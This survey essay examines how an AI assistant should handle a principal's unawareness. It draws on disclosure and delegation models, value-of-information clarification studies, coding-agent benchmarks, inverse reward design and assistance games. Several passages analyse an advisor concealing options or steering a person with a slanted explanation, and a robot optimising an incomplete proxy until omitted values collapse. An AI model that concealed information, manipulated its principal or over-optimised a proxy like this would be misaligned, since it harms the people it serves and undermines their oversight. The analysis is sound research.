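Another problem arises when each side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to both. The investor knows of an option worth 1 to him and 2 to the expert, and the expert knows of one worth 2 to him and 1 to her. If both reveal their options, an efficient rule has to pick one. If it picks the investor's, he would have done better to hide it and get 2 from the expert's. If it picks the expert's, she has the same reason to hide hers. Piermont concludes that no rule can always get both to speak up and then use what they reveal efficiently.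 A founder and her assistant could be in this position, since she knows things about her own life that it doesn't.

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* describes a procedure by Pram and Schipper in which a mediator collects what each party has thought of, tells everyone, and lets them revise their reports until nobody wants to add anything. Payments then give the parties a reason to be honest. In Herweg and Schmidt's scheme, a neutral arbitrator rewards a seller who reveals design flaws, but this works only if people can verify the flaws afterwards, and in practice they often disagree about them.

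### What an adviser keeps back

Many principals can't make or keep a promise like the investor's, so what an adviser tells them depends on how they will react.

*Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) studies a principal who lets an agent choose from a list of permitted actions after he has seen what the situation requires. Before she writes the list, he can tell her about actions she has not thought of. For example, a purchasing manager's preferred spending on a machine is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and is always 10 more than head office would like. If head office knew every machine on the market, it would let him spend up to 80, because when he wants to spend more than that, he wants to spend 90 on average and head office wants him to spend 80 on average.

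If head office has never heard of the machines priced around 80, the manager can exploit this. He does best by concealing the moderate options, those between about 72 and 88, and revealing the rest, so head office still sees plenty of cheaper and more expensive machines. Head office must now decide whether to stop at 72 or also to allow the machine at 88. Both are equally far from the 80 it would have liked, and Auster and Pavoni assume that it settles such ties in the manager's favour, so it allows 88. The manager loses some choices in the seventies but gains the right to spend 88, which a fully informed head office would have refused.

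The manager conceals a wider range of machines the more he and head office disagree about how much to spend. With these numbers, the range is about 1.7 times as wide as the disagreement, so if he wanted to spend only 1 more than head office, he would conceal a range less than 2 wide. If head office already knows about just the machine at 80, he gains nothing by hiding any others and reveals them all.

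Auster and Pavoni found some evidence of this in a survey of about 1,400 retail investors in Italy. The less knowledgeable investors reported menus with fewer products and perceived those products as more extreme. Both findings match the model's predictions, but the answers were self-reported, and people who know less about finance may find any given product more extreme. They may also differ in wealth or in the banks they use.

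How the principal words the permission matters too. If she lists what the manager may do, he has to tell her about a machine before he can buy it. If she lists only what he may not do, as in "do whatever seems sensible, but don't borrow money", he has no reason to tell her anything, because whatever she hasn't thought of is already allowed.

She could also add a clause that lets him propose new machines later, once he knows what he needs. If she refuses, the old list stays in force. For any given level of knowledge, the clause helps her if filling gaps in the list is good for her, as it is here. But it also gives the manager a reason to reveal less at the start, since he can propose the right machine later, when it suits him. In the example, the clause is worth having on balance only if head office already knows of some machine priced within about 12 of the 80.

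Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, study a client who overlooks circumstances instead of options. Their investor knows every available strategy but has thought of only some levels of market risk. Suppose risk runs from 0 to 100 and she always wants a strategy 10 points more defensive than her expert would choose.

If the investor has only thought of risks between 50 and 60, the broker tells her nothing. She forbids the strategies between 35 and 65, where she thinks he might go too far, and permits everything else, including very aggressive strategies that she can't imagine him wanting. He can use those when the market is calm. If he told her about calm markets, she would forbid everything below 20, which would leave him worse off.

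The expert tells an investor who has conceived of risks between 30 and 60 about the whole range. Without that explanation, she would forbid the strategies from 10 to 50, and the expert prefers that she understand all the risks and forbid only the strategies below 20. If she has conceived only of risks between 5 and 15, the expert tells her about the calmer markets but not the riskier ones. So the expert gives a full explanation to a client who already knows a fair amount, but may give none to the client who needs it most.

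This pattern depends on her willingness to permit whatever she thinks the expert will never use. Lei and Zhao also consider a stricter investor, who permits only what she expects him to need. If she thought the risk lay between 50 and 60, she would permit only the strategy at 65, and the expert would tell her everything he knows so that she would permit more. He does this as long as they disagree by less than about 31 points. As with the purchasing manager, narrow permission gives the better-informed party a reason to share information.

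Sometimes the client's ignorance hurts the adviser. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper consider a principal who overlooks high costs, as well as the earlier case of one who overlooks low costs. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder without realising how expensive some jobs can be. A builder with unusually high costs will tell her, because otherwise none of the contracts she offers will cover them. If she had thought of only two cost levels, even a cheaper builder wants her to know about a third, higher one, because he can earn more when he looks better by comparison. With more than three levels, he may not want her to know, because she may then focus on expensive builders and stop offering a contract that suits him.

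### Knowing that something is missing

The principals in these models needn't believe that they have thought of everything. Piermont's investor can decide to propose a contract with a certain payoff if the broker reveals one, even though he has no idea what it would say. The procedure never requires him to name anything he hasn't heard of, so he can make his promise in advance.

*Partial Awareness* sets out the logic of this with the example of a computer buyer. She knows that some property turns an ordinary computer into a quantum one, but not which property it is. If she also knows that any such property would let the machine factor large numbers quickly, she can still conclude that a quantum computer can do this, without learning what a qubit is.

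She can sometimes even write a contract about the property. Suppose there are two kinds of quantum computer, which she can't tell apart, and she wants only one kind. If she learns that a certain company's machine is the kind she doesn't want, she can demand the right to return the computer if that company made it. She uses the brand to identify a property she can't describe. Christiano's user did something similar when she asked for whatever her rivals were gathering.

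A buyer can't always infer something from a seller's silence. If she understands every way a machine could be, she can take silence as bad news, because an honest seller with a good machine would say so. *Partial Awareness* argues that this still works for a partially aware buyer, who has only an inkling of some distinction between machines, if she knows that the seller understands it. Otherwise, his silence could mean that he has never heard of it either. A buyer with no inkling of the distinction doesn't notice that he is silent about it.

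When the adviser does speak, how much they say can matter. Li and Schipper (2026), in *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions*, distinguish making someone aware of something from giving them information about it. Their example is a prescriptive easement, a right to use someone else's land that a neighbour acquires by using it for long enough. If a seller says that the neighbour may or may not have one, the statement carries no information because it must be true, but the buyer is now aware of easements and can ask about them. An assistant that worries about steering the founder could likewise tell her that such licences exist before it says anything about whether she would want one.

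In Li and Schipper's model, a seller who must tell either all bidders or none about a feature, and who gives no details, mentions it if its average value is positive and otherwise leaves it out. The omitted features are therefore bad on average, so a winning bidder who hasn't heard of them tends to overpay. A bidder who suspected this would have reason to bid less, even without knowing what was wrong.

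### Delegating without odds

A principal may also foresee every circumstance but have no idea how likely each one is. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, give the example of a firm entering a new market. The right amount to invest lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The local manager knows this amount but always wants to invest more than headquarters would. Headquarters looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss, where the loss is the squared distance between what the manager invests and the right amount.

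If headquarters has to settle on a fixed set of permitted amounts, it can do no better than to let the manager choose any amount when the bias is at most 0.5 and to fix the investment at 0.5 when the bias is larger. With a bias of exactly 0.5, both options have a worst-case loss of 0.25.

Headquarters can do better by choosing between rules at random. It could, for example, fix the investment at 0.25 with a probability of one in three, and otherwise let the manager choose any amount from 0.5 to 1. The first rule does badly when the market is strong and the second does badly when it is weak, so mixing them lowers the worst expected loss to about 0.19. The best rule lowers this loss to about 0.17. It always allows a default investment of about 0.41, never allows amounts between that and about 0.59, and sometimes allows a range of larger amounts, with limits drawn at random.

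The gap exists because a manager who could go slightly above the default always would. With the gap, he leaves the default only when the market justifies a large step. In Auster and Pavoni's model, the manager's list also has a gap, but he creates it himself by concealing options so that he can spend more.

The same rule is still best when headquarters knows only an upper limit on the manager's bias, so it is useful to a principal who can't tell how far her assistant's aims differ from her own. It wouldn't get the founder her licence, though, because the rule relies on headquarters being able to name every amount it might permit, and the founder can't name what she is missing.

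### A broker who wants what the investor wants

If the broker has the investor's payoffs instead of her own, her problem becomes much simpler. Silence is worth 3 to her and explaining exchange rates is worth 5, so she explains whenever it costs her less than 2. The investor doesn't have to promise her anything, because she also prefers any contract he prefers. She also has no reason to reveal information slowly. In the second example, telling him everything at once raises both their payoffs from 2 to 5.

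The broker doesn't have to be perfectly loyal for this to work. Suppose she gives weight w to the investor's payoff and 1 − w to her commission. Explaining gains him 2 and costs her 1 in commission, so she explains if 2w is more than 1 − w, that is, if w is above one third. It is harder to say whether a principal should hand over decisions to an AI whose goals only roughly match the principal's. That question comes up again with the machine that lets a person veto its plan.

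Most of the results on concealment therefore depend on a conflict of interest. The purchasing manager's hidden range shrinks to nothing as he comes to agree with head office. Lei and Zhao's expert gains nothing by keeping his client uninformed if they both want the same strategy, and He and colleagues' headquarters can let the manager decide freely without losing anything if their interests match. Even the impossibility result for two parties who each know something no longer holds when their interests match, because both would want the same option chosen.

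The founder couldn't ask for the licence even if there were no conflict, and even a loyal assistant can fail to explain because it misjudges what explaining is worth. If the broker thinks that exchange rates will make a difference of only 0.5 to the investor, and explaining them subtracts 1 from the payoff, she will keep quiet even though she means well.

The broker explains only because the investor writes the contract. If he let her choose the assets, and she shared his goals and knew his payoffs, she could buy α or β depending on the rate and get him the 5 without explaining anything. So a shared goal removes an assistant's motive to hide things, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to explain when it is free to act. That reason has to come from doubt about what the principal wants. Piermont's table leaves out this doubt, since the broker knows all the investor's payoffs. The bakery's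 assistant has it, and the founder's answer about her evenings can reduce it. The household robot has to work out when asking is worth the trouble.

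## A household robot that must decide whether to ask

Suppose someone tells a household robot to make an omelet for breakfast. She uses non-dairy milk and wants her drinks served first, but she doesn't mention either preference. The robot can cook what it thinks she wants, or it can ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tested assistants on cooking requests like this in ADAPT, a text simulation of a home with over 230 objects. Each simulated user has hidden preferences and answers questions according to them. An assistant's score is the share of those preferences it has satisfied by the end.

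The paper's own assistant, REVOIR, estimates what an answer would be worth before it asks:

1. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
2. REVOIR drafts plans, scores them against every guess and takes the weighted averages. The best average is the value of acting now.
3. It drafts several questions. For each one, it forecasts how a user would answer if a given guess were true, updates the weights, and works out how good its plan would be after that answer.
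4. It averages over the forecast answers and subtracts the cost of asking. If the best question beats acting now, REVOIR asks it and starts again. If not, it stops asking and acts.

The researchers compared REVOIR with assistants that never ask, that always ask, that write out their reasoning between actions, or that have been specially trained to ask. Without any examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as always asking did, with an eleventh as many questions. With such examples, it satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users included in the examples and 56.0% for new users, which is the fairer figure. The best specially trained assistant satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR asked few questions even though the penalty for each was so small that a question was worth asking if it raised the expected score by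 a twentieth of a percentage point.

### What an answer is worth

The rule in step 4 reduces to one formula. In it, U(a) is the value of action a to the principal, m is her answer, c is the value lost by asking, and E is an average over what the assistant thinks possible.

Net value of asking = E( max over a of E(U(a) | m) ) − max over a of E(U(a)) − c

The first term is the expected value of the best action after the answer, and the second is the value of the best action now. The assistant should ask if the result is above zero. The first term is never smaller than the second, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway.

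But the two can be equal. Suppose the choice depends on what some resource is worth, and the answer carries no information about that:

1. For every action a and every answer m, E(U(a) | m) = E(U(a)), since the answer leaves the assistant's beliefs about the resource as they were.
2. The best action is therefore worth the same after every answer as it is now, the first two terms cancel, and the net value is −c.

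The proof doesn't depend on how uncertain the assistant is, so the question is a waste of time even if the assistant has no idea what the resource is worth. The terms also cancel when an answer would change the assistant's beliefs but never its choice. For example, the bakery's assistant may be unsure which committee will vote on the licence cap, and the founder may know, but the answer doesn't affect whether she should buy a licence.

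In the same study, the researchers also tested an assistant that overlooks this. They gave assistants ambiguous factual questions and compared REVOIR with a version that tries to reduce its uncertainty about what the user means, whether or not that would improve the reply. When both used a small language model, REVOIR reached its best score for correctness, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The other version asked up to nine questions and stayed below 0.54. Another method scored higher than REVOIR, at 0.56 with about as many questions, by generating 20 attempts each time and taking a majority vote on whether to ask.

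When users could correct a wrong reply, REVOIR asked less often and relied on the corrections. This makes sense if mistakes are easy to fix, but the founder can't resell a licence bought by mistake.

With the first section's numbers, the bakery assistant's best action now is to buy the licence, which yields 15 on average. The founder will answer "oven" whether or not she would come to want evening trade, so the net value of the bare question is 15 − 15 − 1 = −1. An assistant that asked anyway, and understood that the answer was uninformative, would still buy the licence and average 14.

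Asking scores 9 in the first section's table because the assistant takes the founder's answer at face value. An assistant that forecasts answers as REVOIR does could easily make this mistake, since it assumes the user knows what she wants. It would expect a founder who would enjoy opening in the evenings to say "licence" and one who wouldn't to say "oven". The question then looks worth 20 − 15 − 1 = 4, so the assistant asks, hears "oven", and wrongly concludes that she doesn't want to open in the evenings.

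### What explaining adds and what it costs

An explanation can make the same question worth asking, because her answer then depends on what she would want. Suppose she judges the licence correctly 80% of the time, as in the first section. If she says "licence", the chance that it will pay rises from 50% to 80%, and its expected value rises to 0.8 × 30 = 24. If she says "oven", the licence's expected value falls to 6, so the assistant buys the oven, which is worth 10. The average is 17, so asking has a net value of 17 − 15 − 1 = 1. If she were right less than two-thirds of the time, the licence would be the better purchase whichever she said, and her answer would again be worthless.

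Explaining also takes time, and in this example it is worth doing only if its total burden is less than 2. Licences may also run out while she thinks. If that happens with probability r and she then buys the oven, the average before subtracting the burden of asking falls from 17 to 17 − 7r. If r is above one in seven, the assistant does better on average by buying the licence without waiting for her.

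An assistant that looks only one answer ahead, as REVOIR does, may never start explaining. It gets no answer if it only explains and an uninformative one if it only asks, so each step seems to have negative value. The assistant has to evaluate the two steps together. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) describes a related weakness in planning programs that simulate possible futures: they favor actions that soon bring a reward and neglect information they will use only much later. A bonus for reducing uncertainty helped in a test problem, but such a bonus would also encourage the useless questions described above.

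An explanation can also steer the person. Suppose a slanted account of the cap persuades a fraction s of the founders who would otherwise have said "oven" to say "licence". The average result, after subtracting the cost of asking, is then 16 − 2s. If the assistant sways more than half of these founders, it would have done better to buy the licence without asking. If it sways all of them, their answers carry no information and the proof applies again.

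The explanation may also change what she wants, and the formula doesn't account for this. The study's proof that information is never harmful assumes that asking a question doesn't change the value of any action. Suppose a glowing description of candlelit suppers raises the chance that the founder will want evenings from 50% to 80%. The licence's average value rises from 15 to 24, and an assistant that judges itself by her wishes afterwards will count a gain of 9, though it has learned nothing about her.

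The assistant could judge everything by its estimate of what she wanted before it spoke, but then it would also ignore what she learned from a fair explanation, which may be supposed to change her mind. I don't see how a calculation could separate the effect of a fair explanation from that of a slanted one. The assistant can, however, describe the late nights as well as the suppers. This matters even if the assistant, unlike Piermont's broker, has no commission to protect.

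### When the principal is busy

So far the cost of asking has been a fixed number. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies how that cost depends on what else is waiting for the same person. In the paper's model, a person has several tasks in progress, each with its own AI agent, and each agent lacks one piece of information. In every period, an agent can search existing records for that information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question and carry on while waiting for the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, questions and answers all have costs, and a central controller tries to keep the total low.

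Whether an agent should ask depends on how much other work it has, and also on how unsure it is. In one example, the answer is in the records half of the time and the person is available half of the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, but one with another unit of work to do should ask at once, because it can work while it waits for her. Asking at once raises the chance that she has to answer from 50% to 75%, but it is still the better choice. For the same reason, the bakery's assistant should explain the cap while it still has oven quotes to collect, so that the founder can think while it works.

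The controller also cannot rank the questions by looking at each one separately. Suppose question A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while question B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If the controller adds question C, which only she can answer, she should start with B, because the agent working on A will probably find its own answer while she answers B, and she will then be free for C.

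Wang and colleagues propose a policy that solves each task and each pair of tasks exactly, then uses the solutions for pairs to estimate how much one question delays another. If the person is available half of the time and neither task can continue without her, the task she leaves for later waits two extra periods on average. The policy multiplies this wait by the less urgent task's penalty per period and counts the result as the penalty for sharing her between the tasks.

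In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was only 0.07% above the lowest possible. This was 18% lower than the cost of always asking about the most urgent task, 31% lower than asking in random order, and 29% lower than searching once before asking. Wang and colleagues also ran the policy with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers for a manager. When she was available a quarter of the time and searches had a high cost, its average cost was 11% lower than that of a policy that ignored the competition for her attention. That figure comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely, though the model's prediction was similar, at 9%.

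The model assumes that every answer is correct and that no agent ever acts on a guess, so it leaves out questions that the person can't answer. Such a question would delay the others just as much without advancing its own task.

### Before a step that can't be undone

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a review of how AI agents estimate and use their own uncertainty, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn that asking users for facts they may not know uses up the assistant's limited chances to ask without teaching it anything. Looking things up, on the other hand, cannot settle what a user meant by an unclear request. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues build a similar distinction into assistants that operate software tools, separating uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions.

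Lin and colleagues also discuss a rule from research on when a machine should pass a decision to an expert. The machine should do so when the expert's expected loss, plus a penalty for consulting, is lower than the machine's own expected loss. So the machine may keep a decision it is very unsure about if the expert would do no better. The founder is the expert on how she wants to spend her evenings, but she knows less than the assistant about what the council will do.

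The timing of a question matters most when a mistake would be permanent. Help is most useful before the agent commits to an action, and becomes less useful as side effects accumulate. An agent that waits may learn whether it needs help at all, but it may also take an irreversible step before it asks. Lin and colleagues point out that two situations can be equally likely to end badly even though a simple question would prevent failure in one and nothing would help in the other. They therefore suggest that an agent estimate how much asking would improve the outcome, as well as how likely it is to fail.

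An assistant that checks with the founder only before taking an irreversible step would ask before buying the licence. It might not ask before letting the last licence go, because that requires no action. The assistant therefore needs to treat the end of the sale as an irreversible step too.

All these calculations rely on the assistant's own probability estimates, which may be poor. In tests with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence in success didn't consistently predict the outcome better than the number of steps it had taken. If the bakery's assistant says there is an even chance that the licence will pay, the formula may treat that estimate as more precise than it is.

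### Coding agents that ask

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested whether coding agents can decide for themselves when to ask. They used a version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, in which the descriptions lacked important context. In their main system, one agent follows the work and judges whether information is missing, while another explores and edits the code. In a simpler version, a single agent does both jobs and is told to check for missing information at every turn. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

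| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete description, no questions allowed | 54.80% |
| Incomplete description, one agent decides whether to ask | 61.20% |
| Incomplete description, a separate agent watches for gaps | 69.40% |
| Incomplete description, the agent has to ask before it starts | 70.40% |
| Full description | 70.80% |

Making the agent ask every time solved slightly more problems than letting it choose, but the two-agent system spared the user some questions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) reports that the system asked questions on about 68.8% of the problems, with about three questions for each. On the rest it solved 76.92%, almost as many as the agent that could never ask, which solved 77.56%. Where it did ask, it solved 65.99%. The other figures imply that the agent without questions solved only about 44% of those problems, so the system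 mostly asked where an answer helped.

Asking more questions didn't lead to more solved problems. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the same system also solved 69.40%, but it asked the user questions on about 87% of the problems, nearly nine each time. The single Claude agent often asked too late. About 44% of its questions came in the last part of the work, when it had probably already committed to an approach.

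A model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at asking questions about it. The article also describes ClarEval, a benchmark by Li, Wu and Chang that removes goals or assumptions from programming problems or makes their terms ambiguous. On ClarEval, a model's single-turn performance only weakly predicted its performance when it could ask questions.

### Taste and future usefulness

The founder can usually answer a question about her tastes, such as whether she would like to stay open until midnight, but she may not know whether something will be useful later, such as an alcohol licence, because that also depends on the council and the customers.

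The household experiment tested questions about taste on simulated users who knew all their preferences. In the tests with ambiguous factual questions, the missing information was what the user meant. Wang and colleagues' agents needed a delivery deadline that already existed, and a script supplied it whenever the manager answered. Edwards and Schuster removed context from complete problem descriptions, so the missing details existed too. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), an earlier benchmark of the same kind, the simulated user answers from the full description. No one in these experiments was asked whether a resource they had overlooked would be useful later. The results are good evidence that asking can save a person's time when she has the answer, but they don't show that it would help when she doesn't.

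The assistant can often split a question about usefulness into a part it should investigate and a part it should ask about. It can read the council's notices, explain that licences will probably run out within the year, and ask the founder whether she would give up the oven to keep the option of opening in the evenings. She can answer without predicting what the council will do. But if the assistant has misread the notices and there is no cap on licences, her answer won't reveal the mistake. She may truthfully say that she would love to open in the evenings, and the assistant will spend the oven money this year on a licence she could have bought at any time.

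## A robot whose instructions leave something valuable out

An assistant that can't get a useful answer from its principal may have to work out what she wants from the instructions it already has. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass, so her reward function, the rule that scores what the robot does, favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then comes to a pool of lava, and the shortest route crosses it. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it.

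Her rule is a proxy objective, a stated goal that stands in for what she wants but may leave part of it out. A robot that follows the rule literally has no reason to take a detour.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the proxy as evidence about what Alice wants, and read it in the light of the places she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a given proxy the better it makes the robot behave in those places, by her own standards. The robot then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

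P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is one guess at Alice's values, with a weight for each type of terrain, and P(w) is how likely the robot thought that guess was before it saw the proxy. The list φ gives how much of each terrain the robot would cover, on average, if it followed the proxy in Alice's training environment, so w·φ is how much she would like the result if the guess is right. A high β means the robot trusts her skill at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over every proxy she could have written, so a guess gains nothing if it implies she would have been equally happy with any of them.

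The robot's beliefs about lava don't change:

1. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero whichever proxy Alice writes.
2. The lava weight therefore adds nothing to w·φ, either in the numerator or in any part of Z(w).
3. Two guesses that differ only in their lava weight fit the proxy equally well, so the robot is as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

The bakery's assistant can reason the same way. The founder had a daytime bakery in mind when she gave the instructions, and she would have given the same ones whether a licence was worth 30 or nothing to her, so leaving out the licence is no evidence that she doesn't want one.

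### What caution gives up

Being unsure isn't enough on its own to keep the robot out of the lava, because a robot that maximises its average score across all its guesses behaves exactly like one with a single guess that uses the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of guesses and plan for the worst of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing one cell of unknown terrain lets a robot avoid a detour that would lose it 2 points, and that the cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points. Compared with the detour, crossing gains 2 points on average, so a robot that maximizes its average score will cross. A robot that guards against the worst case will take the detour, because crossing could leave it 8 points worse off.

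The researchers tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot avoided the lava when it could tell the terrains apart. It also mostly avoided lava in a harder version, where it saw only 50 raw measurements for each cell and had no category for lava. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a program that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the robot was looking for weights on the raw measurements instead of the program's labels. This mismatch made it harder to find weights that fitted and to judge how uncertain to be about them.

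But the robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold", as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit. If the unknown cell turns out to be worth 10, the detour leaves the robot 12 worse off. The robot takes the detour even if it is 98% sure that the cell holds gold, as long as one guess in its sample is that the cell is worth −10.

In the bakery, the licence is worth 0 at worst and the oven is worth 10, so a cautious assistant buys the oven no matter how likely the founder is to want evening business. It correctly infers nothing from her silence, but it makes the same choice it would make if she had ruled it out.

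Caution also depends on what the assistant compares each option with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that rewards need a reference point, and that a badly chosen one can determine the decision by itself. If the assistant compares options with buying the oven, the licence could turn out 10 worse, so it buys the oven. If it compares them with holding a licence, the oven could turn out 20 worse, so it buys the licence, even though nothing about the founder has changed. In Lavaland, the best reference point was the robot's typical behaviour in training. An assistant that used the founder's usual business as its reference point would buy the oven.

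The 2017 paper proposed asking the designer follow-up questions, and later papers developed this idea. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot asks the designer to compare reward functions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. A comparison can do more than a bare question, because asking Alice to choose between a reward that penalises lava and one that doesn't tells her that there might be lava. But the robot must already have considered lava, or at least some measurement that distinguishes it.

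### An objective that covers part of what matters

Alice's robot meets something new, but a robot can also do harm in a familiar world if its objective leaves out something valuable that pursuing the objective uses up. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by L attributes. The person cares about all of them and prefers more of each, but a shared limit forces trade-offs between them, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The person gives the robot a proxy that covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

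If this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest level. If one were still above that level, the robot could lower it a little further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest level may be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. However low a level of value one names, the robot will eventually push the person's true value to that level or below it if two things hold:

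- The possible states that are at least as good as any given level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

This holds for every proxy that rises with each attribute it covers, however the robot optimises it. The first condition is also necessary. Without it, there is some incomplete proxy, and some way of optimising it, under which the person's value keeps returning to an acceptable level. The condition is met, for example, when gains in each attribute add less and less value relative to what they use up, until they add almost none.

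A small example shows the turning point. Suppose a business has money m and reputation r, which always sum to 10, and its owner truly values them at √m + √r. She tells a robot to make money.

| Money | Reputation | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the robot does what she hoped, because she is short of money and has reputation to spare. Beyond m = 5 it makes things worse for her, though it keeps doing better by its own measure. Her loss stops growing at 3.16 only because her reputation can't fall below zero. If it could keep falling, and each lost point hurt her at least as much as the one before while extra money mattered less and less, her loss would have no limit.

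Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies and a combination of them. One is for the robot to leave the omitted attributes as they are, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. This remedy also doesn't help in the example, because money can't rise above 2 while reputation stays at 8.

Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy as the robot works. If the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, her only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it never wastes resources, she can keep gaining by listing the attributes that matter most to her at the moment, as long as the robot doesn't change the world faster than she can react. In the combined remedy, the proxy always covers the attributes she values most and least at the margin, and the robot holds the rest fixed. This leads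 to the best possible state but requires both sets of assumptions.

Revising the proxy works only if the owner knows what each attribute is worth to her. She should stop the robot at m = 5. Suppose, though, that she values reputation at half its true worth, and so judges her position by √m + ½√r. She then lets the robot run until m = 8, where this sum is highest, and ends up no better off than when she started, at 4.24. If she undervalued reputation any more than that, she would be better off without the robot. Revising the proxy can therefore fail for much the same reason that the founder's instructions were incomplete.

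Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) generalise this warning in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which studies agents that pursue a fixed objective over outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best that an agent can do with no information about its surroundings or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The much lower baseline is what a very capable agent achieves when it optimises a goal unrelated to what the designer wants.

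Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer gives it an impractically large amount of information about her preferences. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces something of value, just as the money-making robot helps if it stops in time. Choosing the limit is harder. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a principled limit on how hard general-purpose AI optimises because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

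### Inferring a goal in Minecraft

Instead of working from a fixed objective, an assistant can keep learning what the objective is. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. Earlier experiments involved fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used the building game Minecraft, where the goal was a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with more than 10^400 possibilities. The pair earned 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lost 1 for each mistake.

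With a standard training method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because its early guesses were mostly wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses those predictions to search through possible moves, as AlphaZero does in chess.

The assistant practised with a simulated person based partly on recordings of five people building houses. Simulated people who just maximised their reward built faster than real ones and produced the worst assistants. The best simulated people combined planning with imitation of human play.

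Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with an assistant that learned by copying a human expert. They also had 16 people build a house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order, without telling them which was which.

| Assistant | Simulated person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness rating from real people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
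| Copies a human expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it inferred the mistake and broke the rest.

This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a detailed goal from someone's actions, but a transparent blueprint showed the participants the finished house, so they knew exactly what they wanted. They also couldn't run out of anything they needed, because both players had unlimited blocks. A test closer to the founder's case would include a type of block that is about to disappear and a builder who hasn't noticed.

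The theory has the same gap. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model repeated interactions between a person who observes the hidden state of the world and an assistant who sees only the person's actions. They give efficient methods by which the pair can approach about 63% of the value of the best joint plan, and prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. Their model doesn't cover the bakery, where the assistant has read the council's notices and the person has not.

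### Needs that people leave unsaid

Language models have more general knowledge than a Minecraft assistant, and several benchmarks from 2026 test whether they use it to work out what users haven't said. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with hidden requirements. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's earbuds to hear a podcast, one ear each. The model has to detect that the phone is playing in stereo with the sound shifted to one side, and change both settings. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks.

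That figure probably understates what models could do at the time, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. Newer models have since overtaken all of those leading models. The kind of mistake the models made is more informative than the figure. Models often acted on what they saw first without checking calendars, connected devices or accessibility settings, so they missed facts about the user's situation that they could have looked up.

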